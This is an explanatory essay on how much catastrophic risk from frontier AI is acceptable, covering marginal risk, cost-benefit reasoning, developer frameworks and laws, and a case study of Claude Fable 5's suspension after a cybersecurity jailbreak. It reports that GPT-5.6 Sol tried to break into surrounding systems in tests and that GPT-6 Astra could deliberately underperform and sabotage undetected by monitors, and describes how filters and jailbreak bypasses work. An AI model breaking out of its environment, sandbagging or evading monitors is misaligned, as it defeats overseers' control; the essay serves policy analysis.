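The method works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which replaces a search engine for one person, a doctor for another and nothing for a third. A chatbot could be safer than the average website and still increase total harm because people use it much more.

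### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds beyond the risk from tools people already have. If a library book contains the same dangerous information as a chatbot's answer, blocking the answer protects nobody. This argument is sound for a single answer but less convincing when every company uses it.

Suppose each new model raises the existing chance of a disaster by 5%. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference, measured against a baseline that already included the increases from earlier models. But after 30 releases, the chance would be 1.05^30 ≈ 4.3 times what it was at the start.

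A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon with how much the tools available in 2021 could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for new kinds of weapons, and gives as an example baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, the dangerous models released since then don't make a new model look safer.

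Both companies let the baseline move, however, when they decide what to do about the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had ruled out anything above "medium risk". Under the framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it meets three conditions:

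- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

The third condition is weak when the rival's safeguards are poor. If the rival's model costs $58 to jailbreak, a model that costs $100 to jailbreak satisfies it. Most of the protection therefore comes from the first condition, but a series of small increases can satisfy that one too.

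Anthropic considers its competitors for a different reason. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the world might be less safe. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk while the industry's total risk is high, its policy requires extra disclosure of how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

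These are useful checks on one company, but they do not limit the total risk from all the models, which no company controls. Limiting it would take a regulator that added up the risk and set a ceiling for the industry, as governments do for some kinds of pollution.

### Weighing costs against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis includes what the public loses when a useful system is held back. Suppose that releasing a model six months early would bring $10 billion in benefits but add some chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss equals the benefits if that chance is 1%. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only $100 million, and waiting would be a costly mistake.

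The calculation becomes difficult when the disaster is the end of humanity. The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), written just before OpenAI released GPT-5. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, a great many for one product. Counting the 10^16 people who might live in the future raises the figure to 10 billion.

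He doesn't treat either figure as decisive. With larger estimates of the future population, the same arithmetic would rule out crossing the street, which also has some minuscule chance of leading to catastrophe. Decision theorists disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction for the sake of advanced AI, because AI might help humanity survive other threats. He calls the highest chance a person would tolerate their "Faust parameter". If survival were all that mattered, accepting a 2% risk from AI would make sense as long as AI cut the other risks by more than two percentage points.

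Häggström points out that nobody can apply a tolerable-risk figure to each release separately. If every new model were allowed a 2% chance of causing extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, since 0.98^35 ≈ 0.49. The figure has to limit the combined risk from all developers over a stated period.

Adding up costs and benefits also ignores whether the people at risk agreed to it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, but an AI company can't ask eight billion people, and giving each of them a veto would stop nearly every large project. He concludes that the decision needs democratic consent from voters who know what is at stake. A regulator answerable to an elected government would be an imperfect version of this, but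 it would give the public more say than a company deciding alone.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Suppose a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

A yearly risk that sounds small can add up to nearly an even chance over a working lifetime. To keep the 50-year chance below 1%, the yearly chance has to stay below about one in 5,000, which is close to HSE's limit for a major industrial site.

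How much this risk matters depends on whether people can recover from the disaster. For a $1 billion fire, the expected loss is about $500 million over the 50 years, and people can rebuild afterward and improve the sprinklers. Extinction leaves no second attempt, and a good record so far is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be around to observe a bad one.

The *precautionary principle* is meant for such cases. At a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments adopted a mild form, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger form, which Häggström applies to AI, puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. He judges the current risk of extinction to be in double digits, admits that others may disagree, and says developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small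 before they deploy.

He finds a precedent in the first nuclear test. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by saying that the lack of experimental evidence "makes further work on the subject highly desirable." The test went ahead. OpenAI still released GPT-4 when its technical report said that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources, but that this needed further research.

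The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. If AI would speed up the discovery of a cancer drug, delaying AI also causes deaths, which are irreversible. His objection shows that precaution can't be the only rule. But it doesn't make delaying too long as serious an error as deploying too soon, because a society that delays a drug can still release it next year.

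Precaution makes the most sense when a delay is short and likely to produce useful evidence. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused training on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer while it tested its safeguards. Delaying a commercial product by a few weeks is worth it if there is a real chance of finding a dangerous flaw.

The principle also supports asking for stronger evidence before a developer releases an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies.

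### What developers require of themselves

The leading developers have published rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough. They all call for stronger safeguards once a model has certain abilities, known as capability thresholds, but none specifies how often those safeguards may fail.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

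At each threshold, that list calls for a "strong argument" that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic used to list required controls but found this too rigid. It acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its models are safe enough to deploy. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models." But Anthropic's policy sets no limit on risk to compare the results with.

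Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations. If it has a model that can automate AI research and no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. The promise can therefore lapse because a rival has caught up, even if the model is no safer than before.

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Before releasing a model that could contribute to such harm, the company must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal safety group advises on whether it has done so, and OpenAI's leaders decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, objects that its sections on safeguards do not specify the level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment."

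GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the framework's highest category. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that the model might have "Critical" cybersecurity abilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. For that category, the framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. On September 1, it confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

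The evidence was mixed. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. However, the announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to, Astra could perform badly on purpose without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without the internal monitors catching it.

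OpenAI may well have been right to release the model, but outsiders can't tell whether it met the standard, because the company hasn't published a value for "sufficiently". OpenAI seems to want a firmer standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run of this kind continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behavior.

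A safety case would not supply the missing number either. It is meant to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so somebody has to decide first what is acceptable.

Google DeepMind has a similar gap. It says that its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" but gives no figure for the risk it accepts (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a lower set of thresholds that trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Assessing risks earlier gives the company more time to act, but it still has to judge when it has done enough.

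### What the laws require

The laws largely build on the developers' own frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's rule for industrial sites covers accidents of almost the same size but, unlike SB 53, also limits how likely they may be.

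The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a test. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must set criteria in advance for what risks they will accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the remaining risk meets those criteria. The companies choose the criteria, although EU officials can challenge them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's response to both sets of rules, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. But the framework describes judging whether a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence," and it gives no figure for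 the risk that may remain.

New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, as they do in many other areas of law. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

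| Rule | Size of harm | How likely it may be | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for an industrial site | 50 or more deaths | At most 1 in 5,000 a year | The regulator |
| Anthropic's policy | Global catastrophe, with no figure | No figure; a "strong argument" | Two executives, sometimes with the board and trust |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure; "sufficiently minimize" | The company's leaders |
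| EU code of practice | Set by the company within broad categories | Set by the company | The company, subject to EU officials |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No figure | The company |

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results truthfully. But if the company has never said how much risk is too much, the auditor has nothing to compare the remaining risk with. Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review of its own policy, which it says will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

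Without choosing a limit themselves, legislators could require each developer to publish the highest yearly chance of a 50-death incident it is willing to impose on the public, and its estimate of the current chance. The estimates would be rough, and developers would have a reason to understate them. But an auditor could examine the assumptions, and voters could see whether a developer was accepting one chance in 5,000 or one in 50. Until developers publish these numbers, people have to decide each case by judgment, as they did when Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market because of a flawed safeguard.

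## What happened when a flawed safeguard took Claude Fable 5 off the market?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it from every customer three days later. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government had responded with export controls. The model stayed offline for almost 19 days. Both sides accepted that the safeguards had failed to block something but disagreed about how much that mattered.

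### From release to return

Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for organizations that defend computer systems. About 200 firms had access through the program, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The public got Fable 5, whose filters passed risky questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

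In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. Testers inside and outside the company attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did find lesser ones. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within hours the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges, and within days it extended the jailbreak to longer agent tasks.

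The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. Officials asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico story cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

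At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive, effective immediately, barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Peter Swire, a scholar of privacy and cybersecurity law, told Scientific American that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included." CNAS calls the directive the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

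On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that talks had made "significant progress," and the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. He did not mention any change for Fable in his letter. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

### What each side had to go on

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner."

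The concern itself was reasonable. Since April, Anthropic had kept Mythos-class models from the public because they were so good at finding vulnerabilities. Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, so a method that reliably removed them would have given anyone those abilities. Officials had just learned of a partial bypass and could not rule out that a little more work would produce a complete one. They also had reason not to rely on Anthropic's word, since the company had recently filed to go public.

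Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique was, because a test that Haiku can pass is too easy to show what Fable might do on a harder one. To find out whether the technique exposed Mythos's special abilities, testers would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of them, but its announcement does not describe such a test. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing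 body, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties who advises the Commerce Department, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or had been planted. She argues that the model did ordinary defensive work, and that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at defense.

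More than 100 security specialists, led by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, made a similar case in an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, SC Media reported. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they did not deny that the models could find vulnerabilities and write working exploits, but said other models could too. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* adds that attackers could turn to foreign or open-source models, while defenders would work more slowly.

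These arguments are in some tension, because if other models are just as good, defenders could have switched to them as easily as attackers. The arguments are consistent only if the bypass exposed abilities that other models share, while the suspension removed abilities that they lack. That is plausible for Mythos, which vetted defenders were using for work that Fable's filters block. Mythos was therefore probably a greater loss for security work than Fable, even though Amazon's report was not about Mythos's safeguards.

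### The safety margin

The case against the suspension also depends on what Fable's filters were designed to block. In early July, Anthropic published the categories it uses for cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filters are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test its defenses | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
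| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some false alarms |

The blocked requests in the last two rows are Fable's *safety margin*. They are probably harmless, but Anthropic blocks them so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

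A margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and those above 80 are dangerous. If the filter blocks only scores above 80, a trick that lowers every score by 20 points gets a request of 90 through. If it blocks everything above 50, the same request drops to 70 and is still blocked. The trick does get a request of 60 through, but answering that request isn't dangerous. However, honest users can't get answers to requests that score between 50 and 80.

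Anthropic says the Amazon technique falls within this margin. If that is right, a company with a narrower margin would have answered the same requests without a jailbreak, and there would have been no breach to report. A regulator that counts every bypass as a failure therefore gives developers a reason to block fewer requests.

### The repair and its price

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may reveal something, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not predict how well the classifier would block a different one.

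The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but doesn't say how often it happens. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding.

The public seems to have gained little from the classifier. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Under the blocking rule given earlier, a false alarm is justified only if blocking prevents some harm, and here it may prevent almost none. The classifier would be easier to justify if it also stopped stronger versions of the technique, but Anthropic has not shown that it does.

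Monitoring may have added more protection. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, the system caught 94% of the high-priority conversations flagged by a stronger classifier, while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. The officials were right that people would misuse these models and that some would get past the first layers. But the system looks for many kinds of harm, so its results do not show that anyone used Amazon's technique in an attack.

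### Scoring a jailbreak

Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate vulnerabilities and help decide what to fix first. Jailbreaks had no equivalent. When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it proposed one that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modeled on CVSS.

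The July draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Applied to the Amazon report, the criteria give roughly this:

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking an attacker further beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
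| Breadth | Working on more targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Needing less effort and skill to produce an attack | Probably low, since Moussouris describes much manual work |
| Discoverability | Being easier for attackers to obtain | Low while the report was confidential, higher as details spread |

Under the draft, scoring stops if a jailbreak gets a zero for capability gain. The jailbreak that kept Fable off the market for 19 days would be level 0, the lowest level. Reviewers may raise a level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

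Anthropic wrote this scale after the event and supplied the key measurement, so the result isn't an independent verdict. The first criterion also has a more general weakness, because readers can't tell from a low score whether defenders or attackers have caught up. Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The score would also fall to zero if a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, since attackers could then get the same help elsewhere. This is the problem of the moving baseline in marginal risk.

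CNAS had proposed a different scale four days before Anthropic. Two of its criteria, universality and diffusion, resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. A third measures how dangerous the unlocked material is. The fourth, depth, is based on whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. Anthropic's criteria do not make this distinction directly.

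The more important difference is who does the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each attack, and try it on models from across the industry. Anthropic's draft does not name an independent scorer. If the procedure CNAS proposes had existed in June, the government could have checked for itself whether weaker models did the same thing.

Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the program unusually open because anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the program pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

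By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, had also proposed a severity scale, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Its CVSS-style rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's criteria. The rating is still an industry proposal and does not bind a government deciding whether to suspend a model.

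### How GPT-5.6 was released

On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it at first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Some of these partners could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, to the public on July 9, after the administration approved it, Quartz (2026) reported.

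The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and lost access to Fable for almost 19, and losing Fable was more disruptive. No customer had to rebuild work overnight because GPT-5.6 was delayed. If a tester had found a serious flaw during the preview, OpenAI could have fixed it while few people had access. The delay also did not require anyone to decide that a safeguard had already failed.

Staged release also had drawbacks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objects that this kind of government process "keeps the best tools from users," including cyber defenders, and says it should not become the long-term default. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the fastest way to a wider release. It had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search for universal jailbreaks, but its announcement includes no result that would have guaranteed approval. Without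 a published standard, a government can delay one company longer than another for reasons unrelated to safety.

FAR.AI's results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gave no reason to treat the two models differently, although the tests used the version of Fable that already had the new classifier.

### Was the suspension worth it?

Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could switch to older Claude models or a competitor, so their loss was the difference in quality plus the trouble of switching. Glasswing members lost access to Mythos for at least two weeks, and those outside the approved American group waited longer. Foreign customers learned that the US government could, within hours, cut off a tool they relied on. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* predicts that this will encourage other countries to develop their own models.

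There is no public evidence that the suspension stopped an attack, but that does not make it a mistake, because a prevented attack leaves no record. Suppose the suspension cost everyone $100 million in total, and a major cyberattack would cost $10 billion. The suspension was then worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by at least one percentage point. A reduction of that size is believable if the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities, but the reduction was close to zero if it gave attackers only what Haiku 4.5 already offered.

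The decision therefore depended on capability gain, which officials could test. Anthropic had already compared Fable with other public models when it issued its statement on June 12. The government could easily have defended a pause of a few days to repeat the comparison and try the technique on harder targets. The case for the remaining two weeks is much weaker, at least on the evidence either side has published.

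A rule that any breach disqualifies a model would have removed GPT-5.5 and its competitors along with Fable, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks. Defenders would have lost those models, while attackers could have kept using open-weight ones. But a universal jailbreak of Fable would amount to releasing Mythos to the public, and suspending the model might then be the right response. CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak, with options ranging from patching it to limiting access to verified users and, at the extreme, cutting off the public.

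The government lifted the controls without holding Anthropic to the strict rule, even though the new classifier does not stop the reported technique every time. Anthropic said in the same announcement that it expected people to find more jailbreaks, some of them harmful.
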